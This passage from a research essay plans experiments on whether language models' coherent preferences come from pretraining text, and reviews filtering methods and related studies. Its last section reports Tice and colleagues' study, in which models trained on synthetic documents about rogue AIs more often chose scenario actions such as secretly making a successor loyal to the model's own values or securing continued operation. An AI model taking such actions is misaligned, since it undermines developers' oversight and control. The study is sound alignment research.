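| Human preference text reworded, choices inconsistent | 0.36 |

Removing human preference text lowers decisiveness by 0.19, from 0.60 to 0.41. Randomly deleting the same amount of text lowers it by 0.03, so at most 0.16 of the drop depends on which text the filter removed. Removing text on several neutral subjects lowers decisiveness by 0.02 more than random deletion does. The remaining 0.14 seems to come from losing preference text in particular.

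The two reworded arms' scores differ by 0.20. In this example, training on inconsistent choices also lowers the score by 0.05 compared with training on no human preference text.

AI-goal text seems to matter more when human preference text is missing. Removing AI-goal text alone lowers the score by only 0.02 relative to the full corpus, which is a fair baseline because the text is so rare that randomly deleting the same amount would barely change the score. Removing human preference text alone lowers the score by 0.16. Removing both lowers it by 0.27 relative to random deletion, which is more than the 0.18 the separate losses add up to.

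The differences would also have to be larger than the variation between seeds, with no similar loss on the factual comparisons.

Real scores might be much lower. The assistant that Nutter and colleagues built with modest post-training had a decisiveness of only 0.18, and a research team pretraining its own models might get a similar score. A score of 0.18 has little room to fall, so a real effect could be too small to distinguish from noise.

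### Deletion, addition and backup causes

Deleting text T from the corpus tests whether it is necessary for coherent preferences. If coherence falls, nothing else in the corpus could replace T. To test whether T is sufficient, at least in combination with the rest of the training data, experimenters can add it back. If a model without coherent preferences then acquires them, T can produce them in that setting.

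The two tests can give different results for the same text. In the invented scores, deleting AI-goal text from the full corpus lowers the score by 0.02, but adding it to a corpus with neither AI-goal text nor human preference text raises the score by 0.11, from 0.30 to 0.41. AI-goal text does help make preferences coherent, but human preference text has the same effect, so deleting AI-goal text alone changes little. A small drop after deletion therefore doesn't show that the deleted text had no effect.

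A model trained on neither kind of text is therefore worth including. With this model, one trained on the full corpus, and one for each single deletion, the experiment can test the effect of removing each kind of text from the full corpus and of adding it to a corpus that has neither. An experiment with only the full corpus and one filtered corpus would test only whether the removed text is necessary.

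Redundancy can extend well beyond the two targeted kinds of text. A table of house prices can show how much more people will pay for a garden, even though it doesn't describe anyone wanting one. Bestseller lists, chess games and court judgments also contain information about what people choose. Even a perfect filter for preference-laden text might leave all of this in place. If the filtered model turned out just as coherent, that would show that explicit preference text is unnecessary when the corpus still contains these other sources, but not that it contributes nothing in an ordinary model. A better filter would reduce leakage, where the filter misses text it was supposed to catch, but it wouldn't solve this problem.

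If the controls are sound, a fall in coherence is easier to interpret than no change. Anyone who expects the experiment to refute the imitation account is therefore expecting the result that is harder to interpret.

### Post-training as a second factor

Base models are bad at answering choice questions, which makes it hard to avoid the effects of post-training by testing them directly. Liu and colleagues gave survey questions to three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B, and recorded which option number each model rated most probable. All three picked the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions in every set. Liu and colleagues decided these answers couldn't count as value preferences and left the base models out of their analysis.

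Their method uses only the top-rated option, so it could miss a preference that is weaker than the position bias. Exact probabilities can reveal such a preference, as they did for the base version of GLM-4.5, but a conclusion drawn from base models alone would still be shaky.

Each arm therefore needs some post-training, which brings in a new source of preferences. *Value Drifts* examined two popular sets of assistant training data, neither primarily meant to teach values. WildChat consists of real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, and Alpaca consists of machine-written tasks and answers. On topics such as immigration and abortion, 72.3% of WildChat examples were neutral, while 67% of Alpaca examples supported the position in question. These differences carried over to the models. *Value Drifts* reports that fine-tuning on WildChat raised a three-billion-weight Llama model's probability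 of taking a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38, with nearly all of the change in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning on Alpaca barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive stance by 0.15.

Ordinary assistant data could thus restore some of what the filter removed. If the filtered and unfiltered arms were equally coherent, the comparison would not show whether the missing text never mattered or post-training had made up for its loss.

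Assistant data may pass on a model's preferences even if it contains no opinions. Liu and colleagues trained pairs of teacher models to side with opposite groups, for example Democrats and Republicans. The teachers then answered 5,000 questions from each of three sets: pronoun puzzles, academic exam questions and school mathematics. Smaller student models fine-tuned only on those answers picked up the teachers' leanings. Students of opposing teachers differed in the expected direction for every set of questions, every student model and every way of training the teacher. Answers to mathematics problems are about as far from opinion as assistant data gets, so "preference-poor" has to mean more than free of opinions. The safest source would be questions with an official answer key, so that no language model writes the answers.

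These questions should teach the model to reply with a single letter, and the correct answer should appear equally often in each position. They should not be comparisons, such as which of two cities is larger, because the answers all follow from one ranking, and a model trained on thousands of them might learn to rank things consistently in general. A question like "Which of these is a mammal?" is safer. A model with only this training would be a poor assistant, but it should be able to take the test.

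The experimenters can then cross the two factors by giving both the filtered and the unfiltered base models each kind of post-training. With outcomes simplified to high or low coherence, the possible results are as follows:

| Source of coherence | Unfiltered, ordinary post-training | Unfiltered, preference-poor | Filtered, ordinary post-training | Filtered, preference-poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
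| Preference text in pretraining | High | High | Low | Low |
| Ordinary post-training | High | Low | High | Low |
| Either is enough | High | High | High | Low |
| Both are needed | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Neither matters | High | High | High | High |

An experiment with only ordinary post-training would produce just the first and third columns of results. Filtering would then seem to have no effect in three of the five cases: when post-training is the source of the preferences, when either pretraining or post-training is enough, and when neither matters. Adding the preference-poor versions distinguishes these cases and takes little extra work, because they reuse existing base models.

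Real results will be a matter of degree. Suppose filtering lowers decisiveness by 0.05 with ordinary post-training and by 0.25 with preference-poor post-training (again, invented numbers). Ordinary post-training would then restore most of the decisiveness that filtering removed.

Equal scores don't prove that the models are otherwise the same, either. Liu and colleagues compared models that had come to side with Democrats through different training, and instructed each one to disregard its earlier instructions and give the Republican answer. Models that had leaned Democratic since their first stage of training switched to the Republican answer on 14% of questions, while those that had been neutral after the first stage switched on 39%. Both stages were post-training, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests putting the models being compared under similar pressure before concluding that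 filtering had no effect.

### Evidence on which stage sets a model's values

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, ran the closest existing version of this crossed design. They fine-tuned each of two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction sets, Tulu-2 and Flan, with three seeds for every combination. They then tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases, such as choosing differently when the same treatment is described as having "90% survival" instead of "10% mortality". Models fine-tuned on the same instructions should show similar biases if the biases came from the instructions, while models with the same base should if the biases came from pretraining.

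The models grouped mainly by base model. On a measure of group separation that runs from −1 to 1, grouping by base model scored 0.104 and grouping by instructions scored 0.028. Both scores are low, so the groups overlap a great deal, but the same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned. Of the stage comparisons, this one comes closest to studying coherence, because many cognitive biases are failures to choose consistently, but a bias profile does not test whether choices fit one ranking.

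The main weakness is that OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as in the text they were trained on. "Pretraining" in this study covers everything that happened before instruction tuning, and the text is only part of that. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining one model on different corpora and then fine-tuning each version identically, as a filtering experiment does, but dismissed the idea as "costly and unrealistic".

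Reward models provide a second line of evidence. A reward model scores an assistant's answers during reinforcement learning, and developers usually make one by training a language model further on people's comparisons of answers. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten of them in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. The models scored one-word answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever. One built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest. Another, which the same developer built on Meta's Llama using the same comparisons, scored variants of "Freedom" highest. Across all ten, the Llama-based models tended to favour words about individual achievement, and the Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships.

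Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings. The gap between the two narrowed early in training but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through a run on 77,000 comparisons. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. The starting models had already been through their developers' post-training, which could have caused the gap, but Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the word probabilities of the purely pretrained versions. This is good evidence that values can survive substantial later training. As with OLMo and T5, though, Llama and Gemma differ in many ways besides their training text, and the experiment measured only the content of preferences.

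The post-training studies seem to support the opposite conclusion. In *Value Drifts*, supervised fine-tuning quickly moved models to the stance expressed in the new data. Liu and colleagues found that a second round of supervised fine-tuning could undo whatever the first had taught. Even models that had sided with one party on almost every question became roughly neutral when the new data was close to an even mix. DPO was much less effective, and a balanced mix left most of the original leaning in place.

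These results may be compatible, because the studies trained and tested on different subjects. In their second round, Liu and colleagues trained models on reworded versions of the questions they later asked. On questions that the training data didn't cover, fine-tuning moved the models' opinions less, and making the data more one-sided than about 70 to 30 had little further effect. Itzhak and colleagues used general tasks and conversations that didn't focus on cognitive biases, and in their study the base model mattered more. Post-training seems to override the effects of pretraining on the subjects it addresses and leave them fairly visible elsewhere.

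*Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) loosely fits this interpretation. Midtraining taught an eight-billion-parameter model compassion for animals. Later training on general helpfulness significantly weakened those values, while training on coding left them intact. The result comes from one base model and one midtraining corpus, so it may not generalise.

If this reading is right, filtering should affect some outcomes on the test list more than others. Assistant data rarely covers whether a kayak is better than a pet parrot, so such a preference should depend mostly on pretraining. But developers deliberately train assistants on questions about shutdown and human oversight, so the filtered and unfiltered models may respond similarly to those questions after ordinary post-training. The experimenters should report the two groups of outcomes separately.

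In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give post-training a larger role in shaping models' values. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models, compared the answers with a survey of about 95,000 people, and found that advanced models clustered in a narrow region of the range of human values. They call this a direct result of how developers align their models. That may be right, but the models were also trained on much of the same web text, which could explain the clustering too.

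None of this evidence shows which stage makes preferences coherent. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) comes closest to testing whether post-training is sufficient. It fine-tuned six small instruction-tuned models to apply utilities correctly in decision problems. Before fine-tuning, the smaller models made mistakes on 15% to 50% of problems even when prompted to reason first, and fine-tuning on worked reasoning cut this several-fold. The three larger models ended with errors on fewer than 2% of problems, at least for the kinds of wording used in training. So post-training can teach a model to use a set of values consistently when it is designed to do so, but ordinary assistant training is not. These models had also been pretrained on ordinary web text, so the result leaves open whether post-training could do the same for a model whose pretraining data contained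 nothing about choosing.

### Keeping post-training the same in every arm

Further training can damage coherence regardless of what it teaches, so no arm should get an extra round of training after post-training. Nutter and colleagues trained the released Qwen3-14B assistant on documents describing an AI with some odd habit, and its decisiveness fell from 0.65 to an average of 0.33 across four such habits. A difference that large could easily hide the effect of filtering.

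Reinforcement learning makes it hard to give every arm the same post-training. Each model trains on its own answers, so two arms that follow an identical recipe will train on different text. If each arm also builds a reward model from its own base, the filtered arm will train against a different reward model from the others. If all the arms share a reward model built on an ordinary base, it may pass on values from the text the filter removed, as evidence from Christian and colleagues suggests. Training every arm on fixed example answers and fixed comparison pairs from the same source would avoid both problems. However, the finished models would then lack the reinforcement learning that many current assistants go through, so the results might not carry over to those assistants.

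## Deciding what counts as preference text and removing it

Every comparison between arms depends on separating preference-laden text from the rest of the corpus. Text about some subjects, such as coronaviruses, is fairly easy to identify because it contains technical terms that rarely appear elsewhere. Preference-laden text is harder to identify because people express preferences in ordinary words, on every subject, and often without mentioning wanting or choosing.

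### From open statements to implied choices

| Kind of text | Invented example | What a model could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit value statement | "Honesty matters more than kindness." | A ranking, stated outright |
| Report of a choice (reviews, advice, votes) | "We tried both hotels and went back to the smaller one." | Which option someone picked |
| First-person wanting | "I'd love a garden." | That someone values one thing, with no alternative named |
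| Deliberation in fiction | "Anna looked at the ticket, thought of her mother, and tore it up." | A choice the reader has to work out |
| Decision theory and economics | "An agent who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C." | The rule of consistency, without anyone's actual preferences |
| Description of an AI's goals | "The ship's computer would sacrifice the crew to finish the mission." | What a machine might want |

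The examples about people run roughly from explicit to implied, and filters are less reliable on the implied ones. Experimenters could build a series of filters, from a narrow one that removes only stated values and reported choices to a wide one that also removes implied preferences, as in the example of Anna and her ticket. If coherence falls further as the filter widens, that is better evidence of where the preferences come from than a single comparison.

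Decision theory needs its own label because, although it makes up very little of the web, it is the only kind of text that teaches consistency as a rule. A model that had read no reviews could still learn from a textbook that preferences shouldn't form cycles. Passages about AI goals also need a separate label, and some passages will need two labels, such as a scene in a novel where a robot struggles with a human dilemma.

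A biology text on how animals avoid harm should stay in the corpus, since preference-laden text covers only people and AI systems. This boundary is hard to apply in practice. Biologists write both "The snails moved upstream when the water turned acidic" and "The snails prefer clean water" to describe the same movement, but only the second uses a word for choosing. A fable about a fox who wants grapes is effectively about a person, unlike a field study of what foxes eat.

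A workable test is whether a reader could tell from the passage alone that some person or AI favours one thing over another. This test keeps the passage about snails and removes the fable. It also removes a match report in which the manager replaces his goalkeeper at half-time, which few people would call preference text. Requiring the passage to mention a feeling would keep the match report, but it would also keep the sentence about the two hotels.

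Careful readers will disagree about such cases. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) had two annotators decide whether to remove each of 500 web sentences as potentially harmful. The annotators agreed on 85% of them, but their agreement after correcting for chance was only 0.46, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. This figure may not carry over to preference text, because judging harm is a different task and the sample deliberately included many disputed sentences. Still, an experiment on preferences should publish its borderline cases, and ideally train small models both with and without them.

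### Word blocklists

A blocklist filter flags any document that contains enough words from a list. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built one to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of models with 6.9 billion weights. They had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 research papers on the subject and then check that each term was relevant on its own. They dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. The filter flagged every document that contained at least two of them.

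In tests, the list caught about 98% of the target documents (its recall). Its precision, the share of flagged documents that were targets, was 58% on research papers and 44% when the test also included web pages. The second test was harder because the web pages came from a set that the blocklist had already flagged.

High recall is possible here because a word like "sarbecovirus" has only one use. Words that express preferences, such as "want", "prefer" and "choose", have dozens of uses. They also appear in software manuals ("choose a password") and company reports ("preferred stock"). A diner can express a preference without any of these words, by writing that the soup was cold and they left before dessert. A blocklist for human preference text would probably do badly on both precision and recall. Text about AI has more distinctive vocabulary, and Tice and colleagues used a blocklist to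 find it.

A blocklist's mistakes also tend to be concentrated in text about particular groups of people. Stranisci and colleagues examined sentences that at least one of four common pretraining filters had flagged. Among those that mentioned Central Americans, a blocklist of sexual vocabulary had flagged 99.3%, whereas a trained toxicity classifier had flagged 8.1%. Such errors would be a problem for a preference experiment, because a model that has read much less about some group of people may favour different outcomes for that reason alone.

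### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier can take context into account. Experimenters label a set of passages as targets for removal or not, and train a small language model on these labels to estimate the probability that a new passage is a target. They then remove the passages whose estimated probability is above a chosen threshold.

O'Brien and colleagues used a classifier to check documents that the blocklist had flagged. Their labelled examples of text to remove were nearly all research papers, so they worried that the classifier would miss the same facts in other kinds of writing. They had a language model rewrite the papers as lectures, exams and articles, and added these to the classifier's training set. A preference classifier would need similar variety, since one trained on hotel reviews may not recognise a choice in a novel.

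The classifier's threshold makes a large difference to how much text is removed. The blocklist alone removed 8.42% of pretraining documents. With a classifier that removed only documents scoring above 50%, this fell to 0.94%. So nearly nine in ten of the documents the blocklist flagged were probably harmless, if the classifier's probabilities are roughly right. O'Brien and colleagues mostly used a much lower threshold, about 1%, because they preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

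The filters lowered scores on threat-related questions with little harm to general performance, even though they removed too much text. On threat-related multiple-choice questions, where guessing gets 25%, the unfiltered model scored 43%, and four models with different combinations of blocklist and classifier scored between 34% and 37%. On general tests, the unfiltered model averaged 56.1%, and the filtered ones ranged from 55.5% to 57.9%. A preference filter that removed too much would probably do more damage, because it would mistakenly remove ordinary writing instead of a specialist literature.

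O'Brien and colleagues also replaced some of the documents removed from the midtraining data with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, to keep the amount of scientific text about the same. A preference experiment could do something similar by replacing a restaurant review with a restaurant's opening hours and menu. This would remove the diner's opinions from the training data but keep text about restaurants.

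### Language-model judges

A large language model can label text when given a written definition and some examples. This is the most promising way to find implied choices, because the model can infer why Anna tore up the ticket. Labeling a whole corpus this way would be expensive, so researchers usually have the model label a sample and then train a cheaper classifier on those labels. O'Brien and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to label about 75,000 web pages for this purpose.

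Judges don't always agree with one another. Stranisci and colleagues compared three models that developers use to flag unsafe text. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard had an agreement score of 0.60, but Meta's Llama-Guard scored 0.34 with one and 0.30 with the other. This is probably because their developers trained them on different definitions of harm, since Meta's puts much more weight on privacy and intellectual property. The human annotators disagreed with all three, and would have kept 91.3% of the sentences that the judges flagged and 88.5% of what the pretraining filters flagged. The sample over-represented disputed cases, so these percentages don't estimate the error rate on ordinary text.

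When filtering for preferences, a judge may overlook values so widely shared that they read like facts. For example, "The vaccine saved thousands of lives" reports an event, but most readers would also gather from it that saving lives is good. An experimenter could test for this by giving the judge matched sentences about outcomes that people like, dislike or don't care about.

### Masking individual tokens

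Preference text turns up almost everywhere, which is a further problem for filters that keep or delete whole documents. If 8% of paragraphs contained some, scattered at random, a 20-paragraph document would have an 81% chance of containing at least one such paragraph. Deleting every document with preference text would then remove most long pieces of writing.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They wanted to keep medical knowledge out of models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, without harming knowledge of related subjects such as biology. Their procedure had four steps:

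1. They took a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, and picked out about 600 features that responded to medical text.
2. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features.
3. They extended the marks to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that the marks would cover "insert the catheter" as well as "catheter".
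4. They trained a small classifier to reproduce the marks, and ran it over the whole corpus.

The marked tokens then went through either loss masking or removal. Loss masking keeps the tokens in the model's input but leaves its predictions of them out of the training loss. Removal replaces them with a placeholder, so they never enter the input.

Filtering out tokens was much more effective than filtering out whole documents. The largest model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, did slightly worse on biology, and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

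This happened even though the document classifier had a higher F1 score, 0.94 compared with 0.89 for the token classifier. F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the two scores are for different tasks. A document classifier can correctly classify a page as mostly about farming and still let through its paragraph on food poisoning.

Loss masking would be a weak tool for a preference experiment because the masked text stays in the model's input. If that text describes a family going back to the smaller of two hotels, training still rewards the model for using that fact to predict the next sentence. Removing the text is safer, but the gap can still hint at what was there. If a review reads "The soup was cold, the waiter was rude and" followed by a placeholder, the model can infer roughly what is missing. The random-deletion control should therefore have the same number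 of gaps, of the same lengths, in places chosen without regard to content.

Features that identify text about choosing may be harder to find than features that identify medical text, but experimenters might not need them. Rathi and Radford found that token classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents filtered only slightly worse than those trained on labels for individual tokens. So a language model could label sentences as preference-laden or not, and a token classifier could learn from those labels.

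### Rewriting instead of deleting

Experimenters could also have a language model rewrite passages that express preferences as neutral ones. "The soup was cold and we left before dessert" might become "The restaurant serves soup and dessert." The filtered and unfiltered training data would then cover the same subjects, which makes it easier to tell a loss of preferences from a loss of general knowledge.

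But neutral rewriting is hard because facts alone can reveal an opinion. If a rewrite lists a hotel's leaks and broken lifts, any reader can tell what the guest thought of it. A second model should try to guess the author's opinion from each rewrite, and experimenters should discard the rewrites where it guesses correctly more often than chance. If the same model rewrites the same passages, the arm with reworded text and unchanged choices can serve as the control here too.

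O'Brien and colleagues tried a different kind of rewriting. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet produce false versions of the papers on biological threats and mixed these into midtraining, hoping their model would learn the errors. Instead, the model became better at answering threat-related questions on most of their tests. They suspect that the false papers still made it familiar enough with biology to guess well. Similarly, rewriting a million hotel reviews in neutral language might remove every opinion and still teach a model which features of a hotel people bother to mention.

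No single method is good enough. The best combination is probably to have a judge label a varied sample of sentences, train a token classifier on those labels and run it on the whole corpus, and rewrite a smaller part of the corpus in neutral language as a check.

### How much gets through

Suppose preference-laden text makes up 8% of a 500-billion-token corpus, or 40 billion tokens. The 8% is only an assumption, and a wide definition would give a higher figure. A filter with 95% recall removes 38 billion of these tokens and leaves 2 billion. Catching more of them usually means deleting more harmless text as well, as these invented filters show:

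| Recall | Precision | Preference-laden tokens left in | Other tokens removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 8 billion | 1.7 billion |
| 95% | 80% | 2 billion | 9.5 billion |
| 99% | 50% | 0.4 billion | 39.6 billion |

Two billion tokens of preference text could be enough to affect a model's preferences. In one experiment with text about AI systems, adding roughly 500 million tokens of synthetic documents late in training shifted a model's choices. A filter would need 98.75% recall to leave only 500 million tokens of preference text in the corpus.

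Leaked text should have less effect per token than synthetic documents, though. Synthetic documents are designed to make one point, and the model trains on thousands of slightly different wordings of it. Leaked text comes from authors who want different things, so their opinions partly cancel out. It is also spread across all of training and makes up less than half a percent of the data. Synthetic documents added late in training are more concentrated, and less training follows to dilute their effect.

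On the other hand, a filter will miss few statements like "I prefer tea" and many scenes like Anna's. If models learn coherence mainly by following how reasons lead to choices, the missed text could be some of the most useful in the corpus. Models can also learn a surprising amount from scattered fragments. Rathi and Radford point to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents that contained occasional French phrases. With a suitable prompt, its developers could still get some basic French out of it.

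When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their classifier's labels, filtering became much less effective, even at low error rates. Lowering the threshold for removing text can make up for a poor classifier, but it makes the model worse at everything else.

Experimenters can measure the effect of leakage by putting known amounts of preference text back. They could train small models with 2, 4 and 8 billion tokens of it and compare their coherence. If coherence falls steadily as the amount shrinks, the last 2 billion tokens probably still have an effect, and results from the filtered arm understate what the text contributes. If coherence stays level, the result is harder to interpret, because 2 billion tokens may already be enough.

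### Learning the pattern from other text

Filtering may not work as well for preferences as it does for virology, because a preference seems closer to a propensity than to a fact. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge because a model can learn such knowledge only from a small set of documents. They suspect it works less well for propensities, such as a tendency to produce toxic text, which don't depend on particular facts. They tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for harmful content, and found that these did not consistently resist harmful retraining better than unfiltered models.

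Linguists have studied whether models can learn grammatical constructions that a filter removed from their training data. In *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize*, Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) removed sentences containing particular constructions from a Wikipedia corpus and trained small models on the rest. One filter removed every sentence whose subject contained a prepositional phrase, such as "A sketch of lights doesn't appear". They checked whether the models gave this sentence a higher probability than the same sentence with "don't".

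They built 15 such filters and trained two types of model on each filtered corpus, with five random seeds. The filters had little effect on the models' grammatical judgements. Leakage is unlikely to explain this, because the filters were deliberately too broad. The filtered text still contained phrases like "a sketch of lights" as the object of a verb, and simpler sentences in which verbs agreed with their subjects, so a model only had to combine the two.

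In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for the sentences that make this possible using influence functions, which estimate how much each training sentence contributes to a chosen behaviour. For each of the same 15 grammatical patterns, they set aside the direct examples and picked the 60,000 most influential sentences from the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then retrained the models from scratch without those sentences.

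Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. This held for all 15 patterns, with a median difference of about 12 percentage points. The influential sentences shared only a little more vocabulary with the test questions than random ones did, but they were a median of 4.7 times as likely to share parts of the grammatical structure. For example, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" helped models choose between "themselves" and "itself" in much more complicated sentences.

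The largest losses were mostly in patterns that the models had barely learned, so the results may be weaker evidence about firmly learned ones. The models also had only 67 million weights, and a grammatical construction is much narrower than human preference. But the same thing could plausibly happen with coherence. The web is full of factual comparisons that form a consistent order, such as which mountain is higher or which team finished above which. A filtered model might learn from these to rank things in general. Preference-poor post-training should avoid such questions for the same reason. Removing these comparisons from the pretraining data too would leave a model that couldn't compare anything.

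Influence functions might help identify this kind of evidence. Researchers could rank the documents in an ordinary corpus by how much they contribute to coherent choices, and see whether reviews or league tables rank highest. If they then deleted the top documents and coherence fell, that alone wouldn't be a finding about preference text, because they would have chosen those documents for their effect on coherence.

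### A filter for mentions of consciousness

The closest thing to a detailed design for this kind of filter is a 2026 proposal to pretrain a large model on text that never mentions consciousness or similar ideas. The experiment would test whether a model would still describe itself as conscious if it had no human descriptions to copy. People write about consciousness in everyday language and in every genre, as they do about preferences.

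Under the plan, philosophers would first divide the relevant text into classes and decide which to remove. The proposers acknowledge that the boundary is unclear, including in biology, where a textbook on how organisms respond to harmful stimuli might or might not count as a discussion of pain. Several methods, including language-model judges, would then flag the text, and an independent red-teamer would try to slip mentions of consciousness past the filter. Finally, the proposers would publish the filtered corpus and everything they removed.

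A preference experiment should copy the last two steps, red-teaming the filter and publishing the removed text. Recall measured on a labelled test set covers only the kinds of text its designers thought of, so a red-teamer can look for others, such as a will that divides an estate unequally or a playlist with its order explained. Publishing the removed text would let other researchers check where the boundary was drawn and try a different one.

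Someone working on a similar experiment reported training models with about 3 billion weights and then spending about a month making the filters more reliable. One fear was that, after a positive result, a critic would search the filtered corpus and find documents clearly about consciousness. No results from these models appear to be public as of October 2026.

The most serious objection to the proposal is that a thorough filter would leave a model unable to understand the question. With a weaker filter, the model's answers might reflect only where the filter's cutoff was set. Fiction makes this worse, because characters constantly wonder, want and remember. Removing all such text would change the corpus enormously, but if it stayed in, the filter would hardly have removed the concept.

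Rathi and Radford's results support part of the objection. Their token-filtered models could still write about everyday subjects, but their answers to medical questions were often irrelevant or repetitive, and one described a bone cyst as a type of bacteria. A model trained without preference text might respond similarly to "Which would you prefer?" But a model can sometimes recognise a subject it has learned little about. The same models could tell medical from non-medical text nearly as well as unfiltered ones, and the models with token removal learned to refuse medical questions more reliably than the unfiltered model.

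One suggested way round the problem is to test the model without using the vocabulary removed from its training data. Researchers would check for the odd intuitions people have about their own minds, such as the idea that a mind could exist without its body, instead of asking whether the model is conscious. The equivalent for preferences would be a choice between tasks, like the one Wang and colleagues used, worded without "prefer" or "want".

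Another suggestion is to train a second model with the same pipeline but a different concept removed, such as love. If that concept reappears as readily as consciousness does, the experiment has shown something general about how models reconstruct missing ideas. One critic argued for running this control first, since it shows what to expect from any filtered concept. In a study of preferences, that would mean starting with the arm trained without weather text. Love would be a poor control there, because so much writing about it is about wanting and choosing.

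## Experiments that removed or added text about AI systems

Text about AI systems is easier to filter than text about human preferences, and Tice and colleagues have already pretrained a model from scratch on data with most of that text removed. They were testing the hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment, which is that an assistant told it is an AI will behave like the AIs in its training text, many of which deceive people or resist shutdown. If the hypothesis is right, removing text about AI should make a model misbehave less, and adding text about rogue AI should make it misbehave more.

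### Four training corpora

The experiment had four main arms, each a model with 6.9 billion parameters, pretrained on 500 billion tokens and midtrained on 50 billion. One arm used the ordinary corpus, and another used a version without most discussion of AI. The other two used the ordinary corpus plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens. The documents in one of these arms described AIs taking misaligned actions (ones their developers didn't intend), while those in the other described AIs behaving well in the same situations.

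Language models wrote these documents as research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts and science fiction, and may have passed on some of their own preferences. Each document described a situation from one of the study's test questions and explained why the AI had rejected the alternative. There were about 2,800 documents of each kind per question, so the models in these two arms were trained on a lot of text about the situations in the test.

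The filter was a blocklist with two rules. The first removed any document containing at least one of 221 terms, including the names of fictional AIs such as HAL 9000, AI companies and safety organisations, and technical terms such as "LLM". The second removed any document containing both a word for an intelligent machine, such as "robot", and one of 336 other terms, such as "kills", "dangerous" or "extinction". These terms also included "goals", so the filter would remove a report on a robot football match.

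Tice and colleagues labelled 529 documents by hand, of which 230 showed AIs or other non-human minds in conflict with people. They designed their filter list to catch all 230 while removing less than 10% of the corpus. It flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data. They accepted many false positives to achieve high recall, so the filter also removed articles on science, software, ecology and military affairs. One removed document was a podcast transcript with a long advertisement for a networking course.

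Randomly chosen documents from the remaining text filled the gaps and restored the corpus to its original length, so about 46.5 billion of the filtered model's 500 billion pretraining tokens were repeats. The experiment didn't include a comparison model trained with a random 9% of the corpus removed, so it can't fully separate the effect of removing AI text from the effects of removing other articles and repeating some of the rest.

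The filtered model doesn't seem to have lost much general ability, however. After post-training, the four arms had these scores, in percent:

| Test | Unfiltered | Filtered | Misaligned documents added | Aligned documents added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 53 | 53 | 51 | 51 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 85 | 83 | 80 | 74 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 35 | 35 | 37 | 30 |
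| PIQA (physical common sense) | 66 | 65 | 54 | 55 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 62 | 61 | 65 | 62 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 11 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| CUTE (spelling and characters) | 33 | 28 | 26 | 31 |
| Average | 49 | 48 | 46 | 45 |

The filtered model's largest loss was five points on spelling, which has little to do with AI. Some of these differences are probably due to chance. A model trained on the ordinary corpus plus aligned documents scored 11 points lower on PIQA, but another trained on the filtered corpus plus the same kind of documents scored 66%, the same as the unfiltered model.

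### Results before post-training

The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions, one of them misaligned. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles, interviews and a textbook on AI safety. In one, the model is designing its own successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's current values. The misaligned action always brings an advantage useful for many different goals, such as more resources or continued operation. Each question appeared in four wordings and both answer orders.

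The synthetic documents covered the 2,671 questions based on articles and interviews. The other 1,503, based on the textbook, had no matching documents, so they test whether the effects spread to new scenarios. Tice and colleagues also trained versions that saw the synthetic documents only during midtraining, or only in a further billion tokens of training afterwards. Both used about 500 million synthetic tokens, compared with 5.5 billion in the main arms. The base models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

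| Change to the corpus | When | Matched questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | Throughout | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned documents added | Throughout | 51% | 40% |
| Misaligned documents added | Midtraining only | 67% | 60% |
| Misaligned documents added | After midtraining | 74% | 68% |
| Aligned documents added | Throughout | 9% | 6% |
| Aligned documents added | Midtraining only | 6% | 4% |
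| Aligned documents added | After midtraining | 1% | 1% |

Removing AI text lowered the rate by 14 points on the matched questions and 18 on the held-out ones. Adding aligned documents had a much larger effect. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model's training data contained almost nothing about AIs in high-stakes situations, whereas the aligned documents often showed an AI considering the misaligned action and deciding against it.

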